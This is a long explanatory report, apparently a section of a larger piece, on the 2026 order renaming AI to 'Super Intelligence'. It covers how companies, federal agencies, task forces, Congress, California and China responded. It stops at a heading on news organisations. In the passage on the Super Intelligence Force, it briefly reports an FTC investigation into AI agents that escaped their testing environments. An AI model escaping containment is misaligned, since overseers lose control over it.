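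*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation the government's official response to the industry's safety failures. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who still advised Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Amodei's description is more accurate, because the companies accepted responsibility in writing, including for outside audits, but kept the power to decide whether they had met it.

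Trump posted the text on Truth Social as two pages, one with the terms and one with the signatures. Inside the Suits found no copy on the White House website by the evening of 5 October, so for at least the first week the public had to rely on the president's social media account to read it.

The terms Mascellino describes do not cover vocabulary, so signing the accord did not commit a company to using the new name. The name also has a narrower meaning in the accord than in the order, because the accord's terms apply only to frontier models.

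### Posts, a product and a promise

Michael Dell, whose company sells servers and other computers, put the heading "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence" on a product post the day after the order. On 2 October Musk wrote on X that "Super Intelligence (fka AI) is now acing accounting tests", using "fka" for "formerly known as".

On Sunday 4 October, Musk posted that there would be no more AI, that SI was better and that SpaceX was a superintelligence company. A user then asked whether SpaceXAI, the SpaceX unit behind the chatbot Grok and the social network X, could become SpaceXSI. Musk replied, "Yes, we will make that change" (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*).

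Musk gave no date. The unit's account on X still used the old name when the first reports came out, and in mid-November Hendrix described the change as something Musk had said he would do, so it probably hadn't happened by then. The new name would be the unit's third in a year, since SpaceX bought xAI in February and renamed it SpaceXAI, with a new logo, on 6 July. Musk is evidently willing to rename things, so the promise is believable, but it means less than it would from a company that had spent decades building up a name.

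*SIgh* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Marc Benioff of Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, renamed "AIforce" to "SIforce" and gave it a new logo. The address of its British web page still contained the words "artificial-intelligence". Benioff posted the logo on X on 9 October, according to the time encoded in the post's identification number, the day after Trump's post about "THE ENEMY".

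Siegler, a technology columnist and investor, also found the name in a blog post by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Nadella proposed that the makers of frontier models should not also be in charge of protecting people from them, which Siegler considers self-serving because Microsoft would gladly sell the protection. The post uses "Super Intelligence" four times in about 500 words, including in the title, and never uses "AI," which must have been deliberate in a post about AI.

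Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told Fox News, "I do like SI." He no longer runs Amazon, and the company didn't follow him.

On 14 October, a day or two after SI.gov appeared, Huang defended the term and Trump's reasons for it in an interview with Bloomberg. He had already been using the name for at least two weeks, so the site is unlikely to be why he adopted it either.

### The October earnings calls

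The October round of quarterly earnings reports and analyst calls was the first since the order. *"AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크* (문, 2026), a Korean news report, compares what several companies did and attributes the changes in terminology to pressure from Trump.

On Tesla's call on 21 October, seventeen days after announcing the end of "AI", Musk said the company's humanoid robots were not yet really using any kind of advanced "AI or SI". It is unclear why he used both terms, since "fka AI" had implied that they mean the same thing. He may have meant SI as something more advanced, or he may have been correcting himself again.

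Zuckerberg spoke on Meta's call the same day. Hendrix counts him among the allies who adopted the term after the order, and 문 reports that he promised personalised "SI" for everyone. But EconoTimes' *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump’s Order* (2026) notes that he said on the call that Meta had been talking about "personal superintelligence" for more than a year. That is true, since the slogan dates from July 2025, and nothing in the records of the call connects the wording to the order. His remarks are therefore weak evidence that anyone changed their language for Trump.

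Accounts differ on whether Microsoft replaced "AI" with "SI" in its earnings release. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026) cites a Yahoo Finance post of 22 October saying that all three companies "ditched AI for SI" in that week's earnings releases. According to 문, Microsoft kept "AI" in its results but used "SI" eight times in a letter to shareholders, in which Nadella wrote of the company entering the era of SI. 문's account is more specific and probably preferable. The Yahoo Finance post may have conflated the letter with the results. The post is also weak evidence for IBM because it quotes nothing from the company's release.

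24/7 Wall St. calls the change "coordinated", but several companies could have started using the term in the same week without talking to each other, because the president had publicly demanded it.

### Who kept "AI"

Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, kept using "AI" when reporting their results to investors, 문 reports. Alphabet did so even though Pichai, who runs both it and Google, had signed the accord on "Super Intelligence" about three weeks earlier.

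Microsoft seems to have chosen between the two names by document. It kept "AI" in its results, which analysts compare from quarter to quarter, and used "super intelligence" in a blog post on policy and a letter to shareholders about the company's general direction. The anonymous representatives had described roughly the same practice to Lawler, but with the new name used for the federal government rather than shareholders.

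There is less evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Both signed the accord, but neither was publicly traded in October, so neither held a public earnings call. They may be among the firms whose representatives planned to say "SI" only around the government, though Lawler doesn't name those firms. OpenAI also had its own reason for caution, because it had called itself a superintelligence research company since 2025. If the word covers every chatbot already on sale, the company has already reached its goal.

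### From talk to filings

An executive can easily say "SI" on television without committing the company to anything. Using it in a product name is a bigger step, because the name goes into price lists, contracts and training materials, and customers notice when it changes. Salesforce did this, so it made a firmer commitment than Nvidia, despite Huang's enthusiasm. Siegler gives Salesforce little credit for the move because he thinks the company has always been bad at branding.

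A legal name is harder to change than a brand, and none of these companies is known to have changed its legal name. Even if SpaceXAI completes its change to SpaceXSI, that might not be a legal name change, because SpaceXAI is a unit of SpaceX and the new name could be just a brand. The parent company would still be called SpaceX.

Securities filings carry the most legal weight because lawyers and accountants review them and investors can sue if they are misleading. The two companies that used "SI" in their quarterly documents, Tesla and SpaceX, are both Musk's. 문 reports that SpaceX replaced "AI" with "SI" starting with its third-quarter report. EconoTimes reports that Tesla used "SI" in a product heading in its filing for the same quarter and told investors that spending on research to advance SI, software and profits from its fleet will lower profitability for now.

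The new word matters more in that sentence than it would in a post. An investor who knows Trump's usage will understand that Tesla is spending money on AI, as it has for years, but one who knows only the technical meaning could conclude that Tesla is giving up profits to build a machine that outthinks every human. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, fined two investment firms for exaggerating how they used AI. Nobody has suggested that Tesla did this, but a company that uses the new name in its filings would be wise to explain that it means AI.

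### Why they switched

Siegler argues that the name had become a test of loyalty, and that executives who don't use it risk being called the enemy. He doesn't blame them much for going along, since a president's displeasure can hurt a company and its shareholders. His example is Apple's Tim Cook, who had cultivated Trump for years. After Cook declined to join one presidential trip abroad, Trump complained of "a little problem with Tim Cook", and Cook later brought a golden gift to the Oval Office.

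The dates fit this explanation well. Nobody in the table is known to have used the phrase for ordinary AI products before Trump chose it. Zuckerberg came closest, but he meant an ambition. Several of them started using it for their products within about two weeks of the order. Some of these companies also need things from the government. Nvidia, for example, needs permission to export advanced chips to China. Lawler's anonymous sources came close to confirming the explanation when they said their companies would use the name in front of the president and the agencies.

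Trump's threat explains less than it seems to. Huang, Dell and Musk had all switched before his post of 8 October, so they weren't responding to it, though Salon's *Tech leaders embrace Trump's "super intelligence" as he calls critics "the enemy"* (2026) mentions the two things together in its headline. The three may have hoped to please him, or worried in a general way about annoying him. Benioff's logo came one day after the post, which suggests a response, although a new product name and logo may well have taken longer than a day to prepare. Amazon and Alphabet ignored the threat, at least in front of investors, and there is no sign that Trump punished them for it.

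Marketing explains the wording better than the timing. Dell and Nvidia sell the equipment that AI runs on, and "super intelligence factory" is a grander name for a data centre at a time when many towns don't want one. 24/7 Wall St. suggests that companies will use the term to justify their next round of spending on such buildings. That may be true of some, but Amazon and Alphabet were also spending enormous sums and made their case with the old name. The new term would also be an odd brand for the general public, which clearly preferred the old one in the YouGov poll on the two terms, though a firm that sells servers to other firms has less reason to care about that.

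Some executives may also sincerely think the systems have outgrown the old name, but that probably doesn't explain why so many adopted the new one in the fortnight after a presidential order. Musk's post about accounting tests does connect the word to something the software can do, and Huang defended Trump's reasoning some time after the event, when he could have just agreed politely. But people persuaded by the technology itself would most likely have changed their minds after an impressive new model came out. They would also have had little reason to choose Trump's exact phrase, which already meant something else in their field.

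The best explanation for most of the switches is therefore that the companies wanted the administration's favour, though the hardware companies also had a marketing motive. It is hard to rule out that any one executive sincerely believes in the new name, but those who do should keep using it under the next president. Siegler thinks Huang may avoid "AI" in public only until Trump's term ends.

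## How federal agencies applied the order

Federal agencies, unlike companies, had to use the new name, but the September order set no date for the switch and assigned nobody to check compliance. Most of the evidence about compliance comes from reporters who read individual web pages and announcements. Giella reviewed some nearly ten weeks after the signing and judged officials "mostly compliant", but found both "SI" and "AI" on the websites of some of the largest departments.

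That judgement is probably right, although Giella gives no count and pages with a stray "AI" are more likely to be reported. Some apparent violations are also allowed, because the order lets agencies keep the old words in statutes and in anything they had already issued.

### The State Department's cable

On 20 October, three weeks after the order, DiMolfetta and Heckman reported a department-wide State Department cable that applies the new name to emails, speeches, websites and official titles. It exempts legal language and historical records. A cable is a formal message from headquarters to the department's embassies and offices, sent by custom under the secretary's name, so it has far more authority than the email a deputy assistant secretary had sent to one bureau in September.

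The exemptions fixed a problem with the September email, which had told staff to change "all references" in their documents. Taken literally, that would have required diplomats to reword treaties. The United States signed the Council of Europe's treaty on artificial intelligence in 2024, and the EU ratified it in May 2026. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the treaty's title contains the term that US agencies are not supposed to acknowledge. Under the cable, American diplomats can still cite the treaty by its title, which is legal language, and the department can leave its records of the signing unchanged. But diplomats giving a speech about the treaty should call its subject "Super Intelligence", which foreign listeners might reasonably take to mean something else.

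The cable covers official titles, so it goes a little further than the order, which lists kinds of documents but not titles. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office directs agencies to keep or appoint a chief AI officer, as a March 2024 memo had done. If the State Department renames its chief AI officer the chief SI officer, the post will still be chief AI officer in the 2025 memo, because the order did not reword existing memos. The mismatch is harmless as long as everyone knows that both titles refer to the same person.

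### Leftovers on agency websites

The State Department's own website did not fully follow the cable. Pax Silica is the department's project to secure the AI supply chain with friendly countries. Giella found that the project's web page calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.

The project dates from December 2025, so much of the page may be older than the order. But the page uses the new name, so somebody has edited it since, and the cable expressly covers websites. The four uses are lapses unless they are in titles or quotations. Most likely, an editor changed the top of the page and didn't read the rest, as seems to have happened at AI.gov in October.

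The Energy Department announced a round of awards under the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme for AI in science, to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". But half of the 12 projects listed from its Office of Science have "AI" in their titles, including "AI-extended Interfacial Separations" (AXIS) and a project on the subsurface, MAESTRO, whose full title begins "Multi-agent AI Expert".

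The announcement is a new public communication, so the rule applies to the department's own sentences, which use the new name. It is less clear how the rule applies to the project titles. Researchers presumably chose them when they applied for the money, perhaps before the order existed, and university scientists are free to call their projects anything. Changing the titles would also spoil some of the acronyms, since AXIS would become SXIS. On the strict reading of the order, under which officials "will not acknowledge" the old term, the department could hardly have listed these projects at all. The department did list them, which is some evidence that agencies have settled on the milder reading.

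Giella treats the Department of Health and Human Services as a similar case. The AI strategy the department published in December 2025 can keep its title, but pages that keep changing are harder to handle. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of the department, periodically updates a public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. If an old page can stay unchanged until someone next edits it, the list should switch to "SI" at its next update. Hospitals and manufacturers would then have to look up a device under a term that its paperwork doesn't use.

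### Office names at the Pentagon and the Commerce Department

The Pentagon runs much of its AI work through the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which appears to have kept that name at least until 18 November, when Terrill (2026) covered the change in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. Terrill reports that the government adopted the new term even though some experts find it more aspirational than accurate.

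The Pentagon created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office by internal memo in December 2021, so it could rename the office the same way. But Congress has since given duties to the office's chief by title in defence authorisation acts, and that title will stay in the law even if the Pentagon renames the office. Keeping the name is therefore defensible. It is a little awkward, though, because the office's press releases would use Trump's new name for the Department of Defense but not his new name for AI.

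The Commerce Department has a weaker excuse for keeping "AI" in the name of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. Commerce chose that name in June 2025 and can change it without Congress. Reports that the center published before the order can keep the name on their covers, but if "AI" is still in the center's name on new reports, it is because the department chose to keep it.

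The center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency whose best-known work on the subject is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. The framework keeps its title and text because it is an existing technical document. A second edition would be a new document, though, and when Congress told NIST to write a framework for "artificial intelligence systems", it did not specify the title. NIST would then have to choose between following the order and keeping the old name, which companies have written into their own policies and which would be more useful to the people who use the guide.

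### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration could use the new name more easily for new bodies, because they had no old documents. Trump spoke of an "AI Force" in September, on the weekend of his first poll about the name. On Sunday 4 October he announced it as the Super Intelligence Force and named its leaders.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies, heads the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by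 DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

Trump told the Force to coordinate federal work to keep the United States the world leader in the technology. It is also supposed to reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out that, beyond that, Trump outlined no specific actions and did not explain what powers the group would have or who would oversee it.

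Stan more bluntly describes a body with no statutory authority, no budget and "no place in government". A president can order officials to meet without a law, but a group that exists only because the president announced it can't issue regulations, demand a company's records or fine anyone. It also can't easily get funding, because Congress's yearly spending laws usually forbid agencies to pool money for an interagency group that no statute has approved.

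The Force does have the powers of its members. Ferguson's commission can demand documents from companies and sue them for deceiving consumers. Michael influences what the Pentagon buys, and Kupor influences whom the government hires. Clayton can ask the intelligence agencies what China is doing. The four can get a good deal done through their own agencies when they agree, but Clayton can't overrule the other three, and disputes go to Wiles or Trump.

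Ferguson's position is delicate because the FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies the Force is supposed to work with. Stan reports that the investigation is about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that escaped their testing environments. It also covers METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. When Trump announced the Force, people expected formal demands for information within weeks. Companies may be less candid with a coordinating group when one of its leaders can use what they tell him in a case against them. But Ferguson probably knows more about the escapes than anyone else in the group.

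The Force also seems to have replaced a plan for a single AI adviser. Three days before the announcement, Trump told Axios that he would name an AI "czar" within three or four days. Instead, he named four people with demanding full-time jobs. They did not include Kratsios, who was then drafting the legal definition of "Super Intelligence."

### The Justice Department's task force

A month later, on 5 November, the Justice Department announced a body with almost the same name, the Super Intelligence Task Force. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss lead it. It targets foreign governments and hackers working for them, international criminal organisations, and people or companies that use the technology for fraud and other crimes, according to J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), which closely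 follows the department's press release.

The task force had formally existed for about three weeks by then. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*, relays a report by the trade publication Nextgov on a 13 October internal memo from Attorney General Todd Blanche. Under the memo, the task force sets priorities and writes rules for prosecuting AI crimes. It also absorbs the AI Litigation Task Force, which the department created in January to challenge state AI laws in federal court. The department did not disclose how many people would work for the new body or what it would cost.

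The task force now prosecutes people who misuse AI and sues states that regulate it. The department might see both as ways of protecting American innovation, but some state laws are attempts to prevent misuse. The task force's lawyers also can't entirely avoid the old term. A complaint against a state AI law has to quote the law, and a few federal criminal laws use the words "artificial intelligence," including the ban on publishing intimate deepfakes in the Take It Down Act of 2025. Most prosecutions won't require the old term, because a fraud charge needn't mention AI, even if the defendant used a chatbot.

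Giella describes the "Super Intelligence Task Force" as led by Clayton and credits it with new guidance for companies, which confuses the SI Force with the Justice Department's task force. The department's own announcements show that they are separate. When the department launched its task force, Blanche said it would "facilitate our partnership with SI Force Chair Jay Clayton". The department's 3 December release about the guidance refers to "its" task force and identifies Weiss as a co-chair (Department of Justice, 2026). Dille (2026) describes the relationship most clearly in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*: the task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI and is its main link to the SI Force.

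| | Super Intelligence Force | Super Intelligence Task Force |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 4 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| Where it sits | Across several agencies | Inside the Justice Department |
| Leaders | Jay Clayton, with Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor | Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss |
| Main work | Coordinating federal policy and talking to outside groups | Prosecutions, lawsuits and guidance for companies |
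| Powers | Only those its members already have | Those of the Justice Department |

The mistake is easy to make because news reports often call the Force a task force too. It matters to companies because a letter from the Justice Department's task force may be the start of a criminal case, while they can legally decline an invitation from Clayton's group.

### What "SI" means to a prosecutor

The guidance of 3 December is the most consequential document known to have come out under the new name. It sets out how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that "develop, deploy, or use SI". These programmes are companies' systems for obeying the law and catching employees who don't. Prosecutors consider their quality when deciding whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek.

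The Justice Department's press release follows the order, using "SI" throughout and never "AI". Two publications explain the term differently to their readers. Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026) quotes the nine-page memo's promise to prosecute "SI misconduct" and inserts "artificial intelligence" in brackets after "SI". Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026), written for people who run compliance programmes, explains "super intelligence" as the department's term for "advanced AI".

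Smalley's version matches the order, which gave the new name to everything that section 9401(3) covers. Suppose a regional bank has screened payments for fifteen years with a simple fraud filter trained on past cases. If the memo follows the order's definition, as it presumably does, that bank uses SI. A compliance officer there who read Compliance Week could easily conclude that the guidance was only for users of advanced systems, which the term "AI" would not have suggested. Prosecutors are unlikely to go after a bank over an old fraud filter, but the example shows how the new name can mislead even careful specialists.

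The memo also gives the White House accord of 29 September more weight than it had when six companies signed it. Smalley reports that the memo cites the accord on the need for rigorous internal controls. Prosecutors could therefore compare a company's controls with what the signatories promised, even if that company never signed. In the press release, Weiss similarly urged companies to limit what AI agents are allowed to do, monitor their effects in real time and "welcome independent testing".

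The department says it will not become a "general regulator" of AI. That is accurate in that the guidance creates no new crimes and requires no licence. But companies tend to do what prosecutors say they will look for, so such guidance can change behaviour without a new law.

### Enforcing the name in public

The order has no penalty of its own for officials who use the old name, and no department is publicly known to have disciplined anyone for it. The most visible enforcement came from Trump and members of his administration, who corrected people in public.

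On 8 October, Raw Story reported, Trump posted that anyone who says "artificial intelligence" is "THE ENEMY". Taken literally, that includes his own web editors and government lawyers who quote the statute. The post had no legal effect, but officials may reasonably worry more about annoying the president than about the exact limits of his order. The post gives them a reason to avoid "AI" even where the order allows it.

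Trump's post of 27 October added little. In it he promised to ban the old term officially, although his order had already been in force within the executive branch for four weeks. As of 6 December, Giella still described the September order as the rule and mentioned no wider ban.

The best-known correction by a cabinet member came on 13 November, when Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin corrected a reporter during the nationwide grounding of flights. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration had caused the grounding, the Associated Press reported that month in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

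Hendrix collected some of the reactions on the social network Bluesky. The technology writer Charlie Warzel posted, "Release me from this hell." Another user wrote that, with aviation at a standstill, Mullin was more worried about Trump "barking at him" over a "preferred computer pronoun". A third sarcastically recommended using the president's branding in all crisis communications.

The order governs what officials say, so it didn't require Mullin to correct the reporter. He could have used "SI" in his answer and left the reporter's wording alone. The correction may technically have broken the rule, because it is hard to correct someone for saying "AI" without acknowledging that they said it.

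## Congress, the states, other governments and the press

No one outside the executive branch has to say "SI" unless Congress writes the term into law, so the reporter whom Mullin corrected had no duty to use it. Trump's order started that process by giving Kratsios until 28 November 2026 to send the president draft legislation.

### The missing definition

No draft is known to have become public by early December. A 4 December copy of the White House list of OSTP news has nothing newer than 29 October. Two days later, Giella still defined the term by the borrowed definition in section 9401(3) and mentioned no replacement.

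Kratsios may still have met the deadline. The order told him to send the draft to the president, not to publish it, and OSTP had posted only ten items on that page since 22 May. Trump could already have the draft, or it could be late or have been quietly abandoned after the elections. This makes no legal difference yet, because the president would need a member of Congress to introduce the bill.

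### Renaming the old definition

One of Kratsios's two options is to keep the old definition under the new name. There are several ways to do this, and one of them would cause problems.

Section 9401, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, begins "In this chapter", so its definition directly governs only the US Code chapter on the national AI initiative. Other laws adopt the definition by citing it. The easiest change would be to add a few words to paragraph 3 so that "artificial intelligence" and "Super Intelligence" both meant the same machine-based systems. Every existing statute would still work, but the old term would stay in the law, which is presumably not what Trump wants.

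Congress could instead replace the old term throughout federal law. Rosa's Law made a similar change in 2010, replacing "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" in a list of federal health, education and labour statutes. It stated that the new words did not change who was covered or what they were entitled to. A Super Intelligence bill would need a similar clause, since federal law has more than one definition of AI and a blanket replacement could seem to merge them.

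Changing the term only in paragraph 3 would cause trouble, because the rest of the chapter would still set up programmes for "artificial intelligence", which would no longer have a definition. A court would probably give the words their ordinary meaning and reach about the same result, but only after the expense of a lawsuit.

### Defining a narrower class

A narrower definition needs a threshold, and a good one is hard to write. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had to attempt one in their bill to ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, gives two alternative tests. A system qualifies if it shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". It also qualifies if it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

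The summary doesn't specify which humans the first test means. A chatbot might already pass if it only has to write, translate and do arithmetic better than the median adult, but it might fail if it has to beat the best specialist at each task. "Easily" and "a broad range" are also unclear. The second test is closer to what people fear, but nobody can run it for real, so an agency would have to infer the result from simulations. A court could tolerate some vagueness, but the definition needs to be more precise than one for a research programme because the bill attaches prison terms to it.

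A drafter could avoid judging ability by counting computation instead. California did this in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models, which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For a common type of model, engineers estimate the number like this:

operations ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (fragments of text used in training)

A model with a trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion fragments, would need about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. A company can calculate this before it starts training. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so each year a fixed threshold would cover fewer of the systems it was meant for, unless an agency could revise it.

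Where Congress put the narrow definition would matter even more. The chapter provides for national AI research institutes, for example. If the narrow definition replaced paragraph 3, a university institute that uses machine learning to predict crop disease would have trouble showing that its software met the definition. If Congress added a separate paragraph instead, AI would keep its broad meaning and "Super Intelligence" would be one type of AI.

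The separate paragraph would make better law, but it would contradict the September order. Officials would have to write "SI" on a web page about software that Congress had said was not SI. Trump would need to narrow his order, and Kratsios could propose that in the same package.

### Laws that cite the old paragraph

Neither approach would automatically carry over to every law that cites section 9401(3). Under the usual rule, which the Supreme Court described in *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), a statute that cites another by section number adopts the text as it stood when the citing statute passed, without later amendments. A statute that refers to a general subject adopts the law on that subject as it stands when a question comes up.

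If Congress narrowed paragraph 3 in 2027, a 2022 law that cites it might keep the broad definition, while a 2028 law citing it would use the narrow one. Two officials could then look up the same paragraph and correctly apply different definitions. The drafters should prevent this by adding a sentence on how to read older citations.

Presidential orders also cite the paragraph, including Trump's first AI order of this term, printed in the Federal Register (2025), but he could amend that order himself.

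Of the two approaches, a plain renaming seems more likely, because Trump wants a better name for the whole technology and a threshold would leave most of it called AI.

### Lieu's guarantee and the midterm result

On 1 December, three days after Kratsios's deadline, Representative Ted Lieu of California guaranteed in an X post, quoted by Giella, that from next year "Congress will not call artificial intelligence by the term SI". He made one exception for frontier models that had reached or come "close to" what he called "the high bar of super intelligence".

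Lieu has a degree in computer science and co-led the House's AI task force in 2024. He had also just become chair of the House Democratic caucus, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That senior post doesn't let him dictate what the Senate or House Republicans write in their bills, so "guarantee" is too strong a word for what is still a good forecast.

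The main reason is that Democrats won the midterms on 3 November, and the new Congress takes over on 3 January 2027. A party needs a majority in only one chamber to stop a bill, and Democrats have little reason to help Trump pass this one. The closest precedent is the bill to write "Gulf of America" into law, which the Republican-controlled House passed in May 2025 by 211 votes to 206, with no Democrats in favour.

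That left the administration about five weeks between the deadline and the end of the old Congress, in which Republicans held both chambers. Any bill unfinished on 3 January lapses and has to be reintroduced. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, more than the Republicans had. The best chance would have been to attach a definition to a bill that has to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation.

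Lieu and his allies were already using "AI" in their own proposals. Lieu wanted the outgoing Congress to pass his "AI Kill Switch" bill, which would create powers to shut down frontier AI. In *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*, Lotz (2026) reports on Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator and was about to enter the House. In Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, the congresswoman used "superintelligence" for what she wanted to ban, not for AI in general.

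These are all opponents of the president, so their word choice is weak evidence of which term Republicans will use. Sponsors choose the titles of their bills, and a Republican who wants Trump's support might well put "Super Intelligence" in one. Congress could pass one law about AI and another about SI.

Lieu's exception is the kind of threshold Kratsios might have written. If the administration proposed a narrow definition, it would have some common ground with Lieu, at least on the word, though "close to" would be hard to put in a statute.

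### California's order

Governor Gavin Newsom responded with executive order N-10-26 on 30 September, the day after Trump signed. It directs state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal ...", as quoted by Giella. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which announced the order, has the subheading "Signs executive order declaring the obvious". Newsom said in his statement that "Super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House".

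Newsom's order was obviously a joke at Trump's expense, and its legal effect is small because no state agency had been required to change its wording. Nobody has to obey both orders, since Trump's binds federal officials and Newsom's binds state officials, although Giella describes Newsom's as directly contradicting Trump's. Newsom's order could still be useful to, for example, a state official filling in a federal grant report whose template says "SI", because it gives that official written authority to use the state's term in the state's own files.

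The announcement also describes the order as a way "to actually define *artificial intelligence*", although California has had a statutory definition since the start of 2025. It calls the declaration permanent, but any later governor can revoke it, and Newsom leaves office in January. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom was planning another order in December to let agencies start work on new AI rules before the laws behind them had passed.

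The term "AI" is more secure in California's statutes than in Newsom's order. On the same day as the order, he signed a group of bills on AI at work, in medicine and in the media. Their requirements will stay in force until the legislature changes them. One bars employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone. Another requires them to disclose when AI has caused a mass layoff.

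California's choice matters more than most states' would because so much of the industry is there. According to an earlier order that month, State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state. Those companies have to read California's rules whatever the federal government calls the technology. In November, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards for "AI".

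Trump appealed to other states on 6 November. Inside the Suits quotes a post in which he declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)" and promised to work with "the many States in the U.S. that want to become RICH". He named no state, and a state could welcome data centres without adopting the new term. Like Trump, even a governor who supported the change could not rename a statute alone. In Republican-run Texas, for example, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since January 2026, and only the legislature can rename it.

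### One product and two vocabularies

A hypothetical company in Sacramento sells software for scoring warehouse workers. A California retailer and a federal agency with a large depot both use it.

The retailer needs to know whether the software is AI, because state law now forbids it to dismiss someone based on the software's output alone. The contract with the retailer therefore has a clause about AI and human review. The federal agency asks in a questionnaire whether the product contains "Super Intelligence". A salesperson who knows only the ordinary meaning of the words would answer "no", but under the September order's definition the right answer is almost certainly "yes". A company that gives a government buyer a wrong answer can lose the contract or be investigated.

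Telling everyone to read "SI" as "AI" works for the federal definition but not for California's. The federal definition, in section 9401(3), covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for "human-defined objectives". California's covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, for objectives that may be explicit or implicit. An image generator plainly fits the California text, but under the federal text a lawyer would have to argue that a picture is a kind of prediction. The two definitions give the same result for the warehouse software and nearly everything else, so a mistake could go unnoticed for years.

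| Product | Federal agency's word now | Federal law's word if Congress adds a narrow definition of SI | California's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse scoring software | SI | AI | AI |
| Frontier chatbot | SI | AI, and SI if it passes the threshold | AI |

The table shows why a narrow law would make things harder for the company. "SI" would include the warehouse software in a 2026 questionnaire but not in a 2027 statute, so anyone reading the questionnaire later would need its date to know what the company had admitted to.

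Dickey also expects "AI" to remain in internal policies, vendor questionnaires and governance frameworks. The company in Sacramento could keep one internal list of its products, showing which legal definitions each one meets. Staff could then answer a question about AI or SI by looking up the product and the law. Keeping the list would take little work for a firm with three products, but noticeably more for a bank with two thousand models.

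### Texts with other governments

Trump told the UN that he hoped the world's documents would change too. The United States can choose the wording of its own announcements, but the other side must agree to the wording of a joint text.

The White House statement of 4 October used only the new name. It was about the Kyoto Vision, a declaration on science that the United States endorsed with a coalition of other countries. American officials chose the statement's wording, so it is weak evidence that any partner accepted the term.

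China does not appear to have adopted the name either, judging by accounts of the November talks in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while in China's account the two countries would keep AI "always under human control". Xi had used the same phrase in Washington in September. In an interview shown on 8 November, Trump presented the name "SI" as his own, describing Xi as "all in to SI, as I call it".

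Trump's complaint about "artificial" also doesn't translate well into Chinese. The Chinese term for AI is *réngōng zhìnéng*, in which *réngōng* means man-made or done by human labour and doesn't usually suggest that something is fake. Translating "super intelligence" literally would produce the Chinese term for superintelligence in the technical sense, so it makes sense for translators to keep using *réngōng zhìnéng*.

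The choice could matter in a real agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in November that this appeared in no written statement. If the two countries wrote it down with "Super Intelligence" in the English text and *réngōng zhìnéng* in the Chinese, treaty law would presume that the terms mean the same thing, and under the September order they roughly would. Unless the text defined the term, a general who read only the English could still conclude that the promise did not cover an ordinary targeting program because it is not superintelligent.

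### News organisations

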